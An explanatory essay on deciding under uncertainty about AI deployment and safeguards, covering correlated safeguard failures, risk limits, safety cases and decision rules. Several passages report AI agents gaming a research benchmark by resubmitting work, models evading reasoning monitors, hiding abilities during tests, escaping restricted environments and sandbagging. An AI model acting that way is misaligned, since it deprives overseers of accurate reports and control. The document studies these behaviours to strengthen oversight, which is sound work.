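The company should wait if the decision is hard to reverse and go ahead if it is easy to reverse, even though its managers are equally uncertain about the agent in both cases. The table also shows that, if the company would otherwise rely on the agent now, it should be willing to spend up to 55 on keeping enough trained employees to resume approvals.

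Even an irreversible step can be the right one. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) quotes Arrow and Fisher's original 1974 paper as saying that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action but doesn't rule it out. The OECD adds that waiting gains nothing if people won't learn anything in the meantime, and that waiting can itself do irreversible damage. A government that delays action on global warming avoids spending money it can't recover, but the warming continues. The value of waiting can also matter less than getting the basic figures right. A study of forests in Costa Rica found that uncertainty justified more conservation, but that how people valued the forest's wider benefits mattered considerably more.

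Rapid progress in AI gives companies another reason to wait, because next year's system may be much better. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, presents an investor's model of this choice. Suppose installing a system costs 80 and brings in 50 this year. Next year the technology will be worth either 50 or 150, with equal probability, and a system installed now will capture only a fifth of any improvement. The company has three options:

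- If it installs the system now, it expects 50 − 80 + 60 = 30.
- If it waits, it will install the system only if the technology improves, so it expects ½ × (150 − 80) = 35.
- If it pays 5 for a pilot that makes it a fifth better at using the technology, it expects ½ × (1.2 × 150 − 80) − 5 = 45.

The pilot is better than waiting because it costs 5 and builds skills worth 15. Faster progress can strengthen the case for delay. If the better outcome were worth 190 instead of 150, the value of waiting would rise by 20 and the value of installing now by only 4. But if an early system could capture more than half of the improvement, installing it now would be the best option. The model leaves out competitors, who might take customers from a company that waits.

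Sometimes people can learn what they need to know only by acting. An oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil under the seabed. Fisher and Hanemann agree that this strengthens the case for some development, but how much depends on how large a step is needed to find out. A few exploratory wells may be enough. Likewise, the refund company has to leave its agent unsupervised to learn how fraudsters respond, but it can do this for a small share of payments.

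In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a firm that learns about a technology both by waiting and by expanding it, but can't scale it back. The firm may know more than its regulator and may not bear all the harm it causes. They prove that the regulator in this model gets the best worst-case result by limiting how fast the firm can expand the technology and adjusting the limit as evidence arrives. The refund company has a similar problem if the department that promotes the agent keeps the savings while another department pays for the fraud. The finance department could then limit how quickly the agent takes on more refunds.

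A company also has to plan what it will record. According to *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), information about failures and operating conditions may be impossible to recover if nobody collects it from the start. If the refund company doesn't log every request, including the ones its agent refuses, it may never learn how many honest customers the agent turned away.

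## Choosing among safety approaches

A safety approach is harder to judge than a product because it succeeds when something does not happen. The refund company, for example, can log the honest customers its agent turned away, but not the frauds that a safeguard deterred.

AI developers face the same difficulty with more at stake. A safeguard against a rare failure can look effective for years even if it is useless. Some failures are also irreversible. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that older high-risk industries developed their safety practices by learning from accidents. An irreversible or worldwide accident would leave little opportunity to learn.

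An approach that works on today's models may also fail on later ones. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on a problem for a long time, which gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. When employees used it, it failed in ways that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. Learning from failures during use is reasonable only if the early failures do little harm.

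### Criteria for comparing approaches

Six criteria help people compare approaches before they know which ones work:

| Criterion | What the decision-maker needs to know |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Which failures the approach addresses |
| Testing | Whether anyone has tried to defeat it in realistic conditions |
| Manner of failure | Whether people would notice a failure in time to limit the damage |
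| Cost | How much money, delay and lost usefulness it involves |
| Durability | Whether it will still work on more capable models |
| Shared failures | Whether the same cause could defeat other safeguards too |

It makes sense to start with which failures an approach addresses, because a cheap and well-tested approach doesn't help if it addresses the wrong one. For example, a filter that stops people from asking a model for weapon designs doesn't prevent the model from taking harmful actions on its own.

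Srivastava credits a safeguard only when someone has shown that it works under realistic failure conditions. His framework also classifies a system by the harm it could do without safeguards, so a company can't avoid the stricter rules just by adding a safeguard.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a ranking from safety engineering that puts inherently safe designs first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. For example, giving the refund company's agent an account that never holds more than $500 is safer than having software check each payment, which is safer than telling the agent to be careful.

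Safety measures can take considerable time and computing. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training models by rewarding success) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It also expanded its monitoring, which adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Lost usefulness is harder to measure. A filter that blocks every question about viruses would prevent more misuse than one that blocks only dangerous laboratory instructions, but it would also block questions from students and doctors.

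### How safeguards fail together

Suppose the refund company has two safeguards. A fixed rule misses 5% of wrong payments, and an employee who reviews every payment misses 10%. If their failures are independent, both miss 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%, of wrong payments. But if every payment that gets past the rule also gets past the employee, both miss 5%. In general, if the safeguards fail with probabilities a and b, the probability that both fail lies between these limits, which come from the mathematician Maurice Fréchet:

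max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(both fail) ≤ min(a, b)

The lower limit is 0, because the employee might catch everything the rule misses. If an undependable agent makes 5,000 wrong payments a year, 25 get through when the two checks fail independently, but anywhere from 0 to 250 could get through otherwise. The company can't predict the number from the separate failure rates alone.

Safeguards that share a cause of failure can miss many more errors than they would if they failed independently. Suppose 3% of wrong payments rest on forged receipts that are good enough to fool both the rule and the employee. Suppose also that the two safeguards fail independently on the rest, and that their overall failure rates are still 5% and 10%. About 3.1% of wrong payments then get past both, six times as many as under full independence. A third safeguard that looks at the same receipts could not get this below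 3%. Checking whether the warehouse received the returned goods might, because that does not depend on the receipt.

The safeguard with the lowest failure rate is therefore not always the best one to add to a set. If the company already has the rule and adds a safeguard that misses 2% of wrong payments, all of which the rule also misses, 2% will get through both. If it instead adds one that misses 10% independently of the rule, only 0.5% will get through both.

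To measure joint failures, the company has to run both safeguards on the same attempts. It would need about 600 varied attempts without a joint failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is at most 0.5%. Even then, the result applies only to attempts like those in the test.

Greater capability in an AI system can be a shared cause of failure, so two safeguards that failed independently on an earlier model may fail together on a more capable one. For example, a model that understands computer security better may be more able both to escape from a restricted environment and to hide the evidence from whoever monitors it. Stelling and colleagues also warn that advanced systems might conceal dangerous abilities during tests or get around restrictions afterwards.

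### Automated alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do some of the research needed for alignment, which means getting an AI system to behave as people intend. The study covered ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with harmful requests). For each failure, five agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods and tried each one on a small open model for about 30 minutes.

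The agents tried to improve the model's scores on three to five public benchmarks at once. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score a method had closed, then took the geometric mean across benchmarks. A method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score 0, instead of the 33% an ordinary average would give, so an agent couldn't do well by exploiting one easy benchmark. They also rejected methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

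For all ten failures, the leading method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues also tested selected methods with an automated auditing tool that puts a model through difficult conversations. These methods did better than the untrained model in almost every audit, including on models up to 4.7 times as large. The audits are the cleaner test because Chen and colleagues had used the unseen benchmark to choose which methods to audit.

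Twenty-eight safety researchers also contributed 30 ideas, with up to eight hours to develop each. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a researcher's idea did not improve their results.

This is weak evidence that the agents are better researchers, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas. Each of the agents' results was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If 150 methods were equally good and random variation had a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the top scorer would still land about 5 points above average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and treat the result as evidence that agents can supply promising methods for people to refine.

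The study is stronger on cost and testing than on coverage. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher. But the agents could work only on failures that people already knew how to measure. When they optimized for a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests, so each failure needs several good benchmarks, and rare or unknown failures have none.

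Chen and colleagues detected cheating by the agents in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, which could score higher by chance. None of this cheating produced a method that they reported as a success. But if their monitoring caught only 60% of the cheating, the true rate was about 4%. Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, approved the code and reviewed the suspected cheating, so the safeguards may share the agents' blind spots.

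*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general danger. Even automated researchers that aren't trying to sabotage the work may make systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. A developer would then be confident that its next model was aligned when it wasn't. Chen and colleagues reduce this danger by using benchmarks instead of open-ended human judgement, but a mistake in the benchmarks could have the same effect.

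In an early test closer to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours developing training data for an unfinished version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on the alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released version. Sonnet 5 had been optimizing for that same audit, so the true gap may be wider.

Before adopting the approach, a developer would need to test the trained model with audits that the agents had not optimized for. It would also need to check that the improvements last through later training, which Chen and colleagues did not test, and that the model hasn't lost abilities they did not measure. It should plant examples of cheating to find out how much its monitors catch. The existing evidence is good enough to let agents propose fixes that people check, but it does not justify replacing a developer's usual safety training or relying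 on the claim that a model is aligned because agents improved its scores.

### Monitoring written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. A monitor, usually another AI model, can read this text for signs of misbehavior. Chen and colleagues used this method to look for cheating, and one agent had written that resubmitting its work was "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model." OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) calls a model more "monitorable" if it writes down an intention to cheat than if it leaves the intention out.

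The approach can catch misbehavior that a model plans in writing, possibly before any damage occurs. Its main weakness is that it can fail unnoticed. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of one model's misbehavior and raises 8 correct alerts in 10,000 tasks, so the model misbehaved about 10 times. If a later model also produces 8 alerts, but its reasoning reveals so little that the monitor catches only 40%, it misbehaved about 20 times. The developer sees the same number of alerts although the misbehavior has doubled. Planted cases of misbehavior, like the refund company's planted payments, would reveal the lower catch rate.

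The approach also limits how developers can train their models. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports OpenAI's advice against showing automated graders a model's step-by-step reasoning. A model graded on its reasoning might learn to write reasoning that scores well and still misbehave.

The greatest concern with monitoring a model's written reasoning is that it may not keep working as models change. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that such monitoring had become less useful with GPT-6 Astra. A developer should therefore measure the monitor's performance again for each new model and have other safeguards that don't depend on written reasoning.

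OpenAI's monitoring system also examines models' internal activity and tool use. According to Help Net Security, classifiers inspect the internal activity and pass possible problems to automated investigators. The investigators can't catch a problem that never reaches them, so the two stages aren't independent safeguards.

### Standards for accepting a risk

No set of safeguards removes all risk, so developers need a standard for deciding how much to accept. Many use capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they have said they will apply stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and a model with "Critical" capability could create unprecedented new ones. The framework requires OpenAI to have adequate safeguards before it deploys a High model, and also during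 development for a Critical one.

This standard lets developers test abilities before anyone gets hurt and decide in advance how to respond. Its main weakness is that ability is only a proxy for risk. The same model is more dangerous when more people want to misuse it or when their targets have weaker defenses. Developers can also leave out risks they don't know how to test, which is understandable but doesn't make those risks smaller. OpenAI sets thresholds only for risks that meet five criteria, including that the risk is measurable. In 2025 it left "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on tests, for further research.

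An explicit risk limit sets how much harm is acceptable and how probable it may be. Ziosi and colleagues report that in the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Operators must reduce risks between the two as far as reasonably practicable. Stelling and colleagues argue that developers who set no explicit limit still set one implicitly through the safeguards they choose, and that outsiders have difficulty criticizing an implicit limit. A published limit also makes it obvious when a developer relaxes its standards.

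A risk limit can also determine how effective safeguards must be. Suppose a developer accepts at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its model contributes to a disaster, and estimates the chance without safeguards at 1 in 100. The safeguards must then reduce the risk by at least 99%. If two safeguards fail 5% and 10% of the time and their failures are independent, the remaining risk is 1 in 20,000, which is within the limit. If the weaker one fails whenever the stronger one does, the remaining risk is 1 in 2,000, five times the limit.

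The main weakness of explicit limits is that risk estimates may be little better than guesses, because there are few past disasters to learn from. A developer could justify a risky decision with a convenient guess that looks precise. It could also stay within the limit for each risk and still accept too much risk in total. Ten independent risks of 1 in 1,000 per year add up to about 1 in 100 per year. Stelling and colleagues assessed the published safety frameworks of twelve developers and found that all scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. The assessment covered only the documents, so some developers may have had clearer limits internally.

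Assessing marginal risk, the risk a system adds compared with a stated baseline, avoids some of this difficulty. If attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, withholding a model deprives its users of some benefit and may prevent no harm. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as overall risk does not increase.

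Risk can accumulate if the baseline rises with each release. Suppose a developer releases any model that is no more than 10% riskier than its previous one. After eight releases, the risk could be 1.1⁸, or more than twice the original level, even though every model passed. If the developer had kept its original baseline, it would have rejected the second release. The same can happen when competitors use each other's models as baselines. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic and note that developers variously compare their models with human performance, earlier conditions, their own last model or a competitor's. A fixed baseline would reveal the drift, and a developer could still measure what its latest model added.

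### What a safety case can show

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes the history of safety cases in safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them to explain why their systems are safe enough. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, divide a safety case into claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them.

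For example, the refund company might claim that its agent will not lose more than $50,000 in a month. Its evidence could be a test showing that the payment software always stops payments at that total. The argument would be that the agent has no other way to send money. A reviewer can look for another way, such as store credit. The main advantage of a safety case over a list of test results is that the reviewer can see which assumption to challenge.

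Lee and colleagues explain why the method is harder to apply to AI. Engineers design an aircraft to a specification, but developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. There may be no correct answer to judge the model against, so the argument often becomes that it is no worse than an existing system, which brings back the problem of choosing a baseline. A company that uses another developer's model may also not be told when an update changes it.

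The most serious weakness of a safety case is that it can't rule out risks nobody has thought of. Suppose a developer shows that the hazards it has listed carry a 0.1% chance of disaster. A reviewer thinks there is a 5% chance that the list omits something important, and that if it does, the chance of disaster is 10%. The overall chance is then 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 10%, or about 0.6%. Even perfect safeguards against the listed hazards would only reduce it to 0.5%. To reduce it further, the developer has to search for missing hazards, for instance by paying outsiders to attack the system, or limit what the system could do if something unexpected happened.

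These standards work better together. An explicit limit can define how much risk is acceptable, a capability threshold can determine when the developer should examine a model more closely, and a safety case can set out why the model stays within the limit. Marginal risk is useful for comparing available options, but on its own it can't show that any of them is safe enough.

### When the evidence is inconclusive

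All these standards need a rule for cases in which nobody can tell whether a model meets them. Suppose a developer wants 95% confidence before it abandons its default assumption. The default then decides every case in which the chance of danger is between 5% and 95%. A developer that assumes a model is safe will release it without extra safeguards even when the chance of danger is 90%, while one that assumes it is dangerous will add safeguards even when the chance is only 10%.

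The evidence threshold can help a developer choose the default. If leaving out necessary safeguards would be 19 times as bad as adding unnecessary ones, the developer should add them whenever the chance of danger is above 5%.

OpenAI has defaulted to caution when a model's risk was uncertain. Coulton's *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose ‘High’ Risk* (2025) reported that the company was assuming its new models could pose a high risk. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. On 7 August, it said that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capability in the unreleased Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) then described preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the threshold. OpenAI applied its strictest controls and kept many Astra workloads paused until it could upgrade their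 environments. On 1 September, it classified Astra as Critical.

In this case, waiting for proof would have delayed the controls by more than three weeks. One case can't show that applying safeguards before there is proof is the right policy in general, because some models turn out not to need them. The phrase "cannot rule out" is also too vague to serve as a rule, since developers can rarely rule anything out completely. It would be more informative to say that the probability is above 5%, or that the tests can't show it to be lower.

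Anthropic has separate thresholds for help with known chemical and biological weapons and for help with novel ones. In June 2026 it judged that its model Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons, although it said the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. With separate thresholds, a developer can respond to one danger without claiming that the other is present. But "not crossed" can mean that the tests gave good evidence of safety, or only that they did not establish danger, so readers need to know whether the developer assumes safety or danger when tests are inconclusive.

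Defaults also affect developers' incentives to test. If a developer may release a model unless tests show that it is dangerous, it gains by running fewer or weaker tests. A developer that must add expensive safeguards until tests show they are unnecessary has a reason to pay for good tests, but also to exaggerate reassuring results. Developers also have to choose a default for day-to-day monitoring. When OpenAI's monitors report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

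### Safety cases before training

A company usually makes a safety case before it puts a product into use. That may be too late for an AI model that can attack other computers while it is still in training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run for a frontier model. Ideally, this would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that it will be difficult to make such cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

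Its guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. For example, developers should avoid rewarding models that exploit flaws in their tasks, keep records that nobody can alter, and stop training if a model recognizes that it is being tested more often than a set limit allows. An alert system should be able to pause a run automatically. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, so a developer would still need a separate argument for using the model internally or releasing it. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that the plan would be enough but thinks fully implementing it would be a great improvement on current practice. He also reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a shared standards body by early 2027.

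By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. It now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. It also trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out of the restricted environment. These commitments are more specific than the September proposal, but outsiders would need to see the safety cases to judge whether their arguments are sound.

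Around the start of December, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A company would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate before its models passed each limit. The first limit would focus on whether people can still monitor the models, because OpenAI has found that monitoring becomes harder as capability increases. A company could therefore build a more capable model only if its safeguards would keep working.

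The proposal needs a measure of capability that all developers can use. OpenAI suggests combining other tests with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without reaching the next limit. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, and the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

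## Deciding when people disagree about the probabilities

A standard such as a risk limit is hard to apply when informed people disagree about the risk. At the refund company, the operations manager puts the chance that the agent is undependable at 10%, while the head of fraud prevention puts it at 50%, though both have studied the same records.

Deep uncertainty exists when people do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or the model that produces them. A throw of a fair die is uncertain only in the ordinary sense, because everyone accepts that each number has a one in six chance. *Embedding Some Benefit-Cost Concepts into Decision Support Processes with Deep Uncertainty* (2014) credits the technical definition to a 2003 work by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes. Other researchers use the terms "Knightian uncertainty" or "ambiguity", according to *Robustness to Model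 Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026). Climate policy is a standard example, because experts disagree about how to model the economic damage from warming. The wide spread of AI timelines is another example.

### What people are disagreeing about

People who choose differently may disagree about facts, models, values or the meaning of a word, and each kind of disagreement needs a different remedy:

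| Disagreement | Example from the refund company | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | How many of last year's payments were wrong | Check the records or collect better ones |
| Models | How fraudsters will respond when nobody approves payments | Find a test on which the models predict different results |
| Values | Whether refusing an honest customer is worse than paying a dishonest one | Negotiate, or agree on who decides |
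| Meaning | Whether a "dependable" agent gets 98% or 99% of refunds right | Agree on a definition and compare estimates again |

It makes sense to check first whether people mean the same thing by the claim, because that is usually the easiest question to settle. If the operations manager takes it to mean 98% and the head of fraud prevention takes it to mean 99%, they could give very different probabilities while expecting the same number of errors.

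People who disagree about models often think they disagree about facts, so they waste money on data that can't settle the disagreement. Suppose the agent catches 50 frauds a month. The operations manager thinks it catches 90% of attempts, so there are about 56 attempts and 6 get through. The head of fraud prevention thinks it catches 25%, so there are 200 attempts and 150 get through. Another year of the same monthly counts would fit both views equally well, so the company needs a different kind of evidence, such as the share of planted frauds the agent catches. Mukundan and colleagues describe the same problem with disease counts, which depend on both how many people are infected and how many infections doctors detect.

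To find out whether values are involved, each manager can say what the company should do if the other's probability were correct. If they would choose differently given the same probability, better estimates alone won't resolve their disagreement.

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, find a similar mixture among people who work on AI policy. Some focus on present harms such as biased algorithms, and others on the dangers of much more advanced systems. They disagree about how much uncertainty is acceptable before acting, which is partly a matter of values. They also disagree about models, specifically whether the failures of today's systems are early, small-scale versions of the failures advanced ones will have.

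### Three decision rules on one table

The managers may have to decide before they settle any of this, and a new option can make that easier. Suppose the company designs a capped deployment, in which the agent pays small refunds by itself and stops once it reaches a monthly total. This keeps most of the savings and greatly limits the damage. As before, the figures are in thousands of dollars relative to human approval:

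| | The agent is dependable | The agent is not dependable | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full deployment | +100 | −600 | −600 | 600 |
| Capped deployment | +70 | −60 | −60 | 60 |
| Human approval | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The company should still keep human approval under the worst-case rule (the minimax rule, which Jeffrey called extremely pessimistic), because that option's worst outcome is the least bad.

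An action's regret is the difference between what it yields and what the best action would have yielded in the same circumstances. If the agent is dependable, full deployment would have been best, so the cap has a regret of 30 and human approval has a regret of 100. If the agent isn't dependable, human approval would have been best, so the cap has a regret of 60 and full deployment has a regret of 600. The minimax regret rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest, which here is the cap.

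Neither rule uses probabilities. Expected value does, and it gives these results:

| Chance that the agent is undependable | Full deployment | Capped deployment | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | **86** | 67 | 0 |
| 10% | 30 | **57** | 0 |
| 50% | −250 | **5** | 0 |
| 60% | −320 | −8 | **0** |

If q is the chance that the agent is undependable, full deployment yields 100 − 700q and the cap yields 70 − 130q. The cap is better than full deployment when q is above 30/570, or about 5%, and better than human approval when q is below 70/130, or about 54%. The two managers can therefore agree on the cap even though one puts q at 10% and the other puts it at 50%.

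The cap also raises the threshold for full deployment, because the company now has to compare full deployment with the cap, which is a better alternative than human approval. Full deployment gains only 30 more than the cap if the agent is dependable and loses 540 more if it isn't, so the probability that the agent is dependable now has to be at least 540/570, or about 95%, up from about 86%. The managers' original estimate of 90% is no longer enough to justify full deployment.

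### Objections to each rule

In climate policy, too, the worst-case rule often leads to decisions that are too conservative, according to *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025). The rule's results also depend on which disasters people think of. Suppose somebody points out that a dishonest employee could approve $1 million of false refunds. Employees would still approve every refund under human approval and the larger ones under the cap, so the worst outcome for both options is now −1,000 or worse. Under the worst-case rule, the company should then switch to full deployment, even if such an employee is extremely unlikely.

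The rule is easier to defend when the worst case is ruinous, nobody can say how unlikely it is, and the safe option gives up little. A company that would go bankrupt if it lost 600 might reasonably refuse full deployment without arguing about the odds.

Minimax regret is less pessimistic, but it also ignores probabilities. Under this rule, the company should choose the cap even if everyone agrees that the agent is 99.9% likely to be dependable.

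Regret also depends on which options are on the list. Suppose the company considers withdrawing the agent, so that employees no longer see its proposals. This gains 60 if the agent is undependable, because its bad proposals have been misleading employees, and loses 50 if it is dependable, because employees have to do more work. The largest regrets are now 660 for full deployment, 120 for the cap, 100 for human approval and 150 for withdrawal. Under minimax regret, adding withdrawal means the company should switch from the cap to human approval, even though it won't withdraw the agent. Expected value doesn't have this problem, since adding an option never changes the order of the others.

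A supporter of minimax regret could reply that the new option reveals a real opportunity that the company would be sorry to miss. That explains why the regrets change, but it's a poor reason to change one's mind about two options whose own results are the same as before. A company that uses the rule should at least list its options before calculating any regrets, so that nobody can add one just to change the decision.

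The main objection to using expected value is that it requires the probabilities people are disputing. But the example of the two managers shows that a rough range can be enough.

### When the evidence allows a range

The econometrician Charles Manski is known for his work on partial identification, a way to draw conclusions when the evidence narrows a quantity to a range but not to a single value. Suppose the company re-marks 1,000 of the agent's payments. It can settle 900 and finds 891 of those correct. It can't settle the other 100 because the customers never answered its questions.

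Without any assumption about the 100 missing cases, the success rate in this sample could be anywhere from 89.1%, if all those payments were wrong, to 99.1%, if all were right. Re-marking 10,000 payments would leave nearly the same range if a tenth of the customers still didn't answer. People usually assume that the missing cases resemble the rest, which gives a success rate of 99%, exactly the company's target, but customers who lied are probably less willing to answer.

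The company can narrow the range by tracing some of those customers or by making an assumption it is willing to defend. For instance, if the error rate among unsettled payments is at most five times the 1% rate among settled ones, at least 98.6% of the payments were correct. Anyone who doubts the assumption can see how much the conclusion depends on it.

Mukundan and colleagues, citing Manski, say that a regulator should ask whether an action remains justified throughout the range the evidence allows. If the evidence allows any q from 10% to 50%, the cap is always the best option. If the range is 2% to 50%, no option is always best, but the company can compare how far each could fall short of the best one. The cap could fall short by up to 19, when q is 2%, human approval by up to 86, and full deployment by up to 255.

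This method combines expected value with regret, and it is usually better than either alone when people can agree on a range of probabilities. It leaves out probabilities that nobody believes and doesn't require anyone to choose a single number. If the range were 0% to 100%, the largest shortfalls would be the regrets in the first table, and the method would be the same as minimax regret. How much the method adds therefore depends on how much evidence there is to rule out the extremes.

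### Robust decision-making

A real decision may depend on a dozen disputed quantities instead of one. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe a method for such cases that they developed at the RAND Corporation, a research organization. Analysts usually predict the future first and then recommend the best action for it. People who dislike the recommendation can then attack the prediction, and the argument may never reach the choice itself. Robust decision-making runs the analysis "backward", starting from a plan and looking for the conditions in which it fails:

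1. The parties agree on their goals, the options and the uncertainties that matter.
2. Analysts use a computer model to calculate how a plan performs under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions.
3. They search the results for the conditions that best separate success from failure.
4. The parties look for changes that would protect the plan in those conditions, and decide whether the protection is worth its cost.

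They repeat the cycle until they settle on a plan that does well over a wide range of futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

A water agency in Southern California used the method to review a 25-year plan that had left out climate change. The analysts ran the plan through 200 cases and counted it as a failure if it cost at least 20% more than originally estimated. It failed in about 120 cases. These failures occurred only when three things happened together: rainfall dropped by at least 10%, less of it reached the underground water supply, and climate change affected imported water more than expected.

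In the model, the analysts then had the agency check its supplies every five years and respond if a shortage was developing. This change alone cut the number of failures from about 120 to 30. The agency chose a version with some extra recycling and storage, which had 25 failures. According to Lempert and colleagues, the plan won support even from residents who doubted climate change. Residents didn't have to agree on a forecast to see what the plan would do if the climate did change.

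The method can also expose an assumption that determines the result. In 2007, before the US Congress renewed a program that shared the cost of terrorism insurance, two government bodies expected the program to cost taxpayers money because they assumed Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. RAND varied 17 quantities and found that the program saved taxpayers money under almost any other assumption about those payments.

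These examples are encouraging, though the people reporting them also invented the method. A plan that fails in 25 of 200 cases doesn't have a 12.5% chance of failing, because the analysts chose the cases to cover the possibilities, and some are much more likely than others. Analysts must also choose how far each quantity can vary, so a party can still influence the result by leaving out an awkward possibility. And people still need at least rough probabilities to decide how much extra cost to accept for protection against unlikely conditions.

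The refund company can do a small version by hand. The cap is the natural plan to test, and its most questionable assumption is that the cap really limits the damage. Suppose the agent could get around it by issuing store credit, so that an undependable agent loses 300 instead of 60:

| Chance that the agent is undependable | The cap holds | The agent can get around the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57 | 33 |
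| 50% | 5 | −115 |

As with the water plan, the cap is worse than human approval only when two things go wrong together, so the managers' agreement depends on the cap holding. They should find out whether the agent can issue store credit, but they don't have to settle whether 10% or 50% is right.

### Precautionary principles

Many people think protection should come first when a possible harm is serious. Precautionary principles express this idea, but they differ greatly in strength. Governments adopted a fairly weak one in the Rio Declaration at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under it, scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective protection when serious or irreversible damage threatens the environment. A strong version forbids an activity until its supporters show that it is safe.

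The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, including doing nothing. For example, a developer might have a model that finds security flaws in software. Releasing it could help attackers, but withholding it could leave in place flaws that defenders would have repaired. If the developer has to prove that its choice is safe, it can't do either.

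Supporters can avoid this result by placing the burden of proof only on people who want to change something. But then harms go unexamined just because they are familiar. The refund company's employees already refuse some honest customers by mistake, and those customers are no better off than if an AI system had refused them.

A better reply is to limit the principle to ruin, meaning harm from which nobody could recover. The principle is then a clear guide when only one option risks ruin, but not when several do, for example if a government fears both losing control of advanced AI and losing a war to a rival that has it.

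The weak version avoids the objection, but judging whether a measure is "cost-effective" still requires probabilities. The cap, for example, is cost-effective protection against the risks of full deployment only when the chance of an undependable agent is above about 5%. The weak principle therefore leads to much the same decisions as the evidence threshold. Its main use is to rule out the excuse that nothing should be done until the danger is certain.

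### How much evidence AI policy needs

Governments making AI policy face what Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the "evidence dilemma" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. AI changes quickly, while evidence about its effects takes time to collect. A government that acts too early may adopt rules that don't work or do harm, but one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious dangers. The evidence is strong for some risks, such as harm from AI-generated media, but for risks from future systems it consists mainly of modeling, laboratory studies and theory. Waiting may not improve the evidence on future systems much, since Bengio and colleagues also report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

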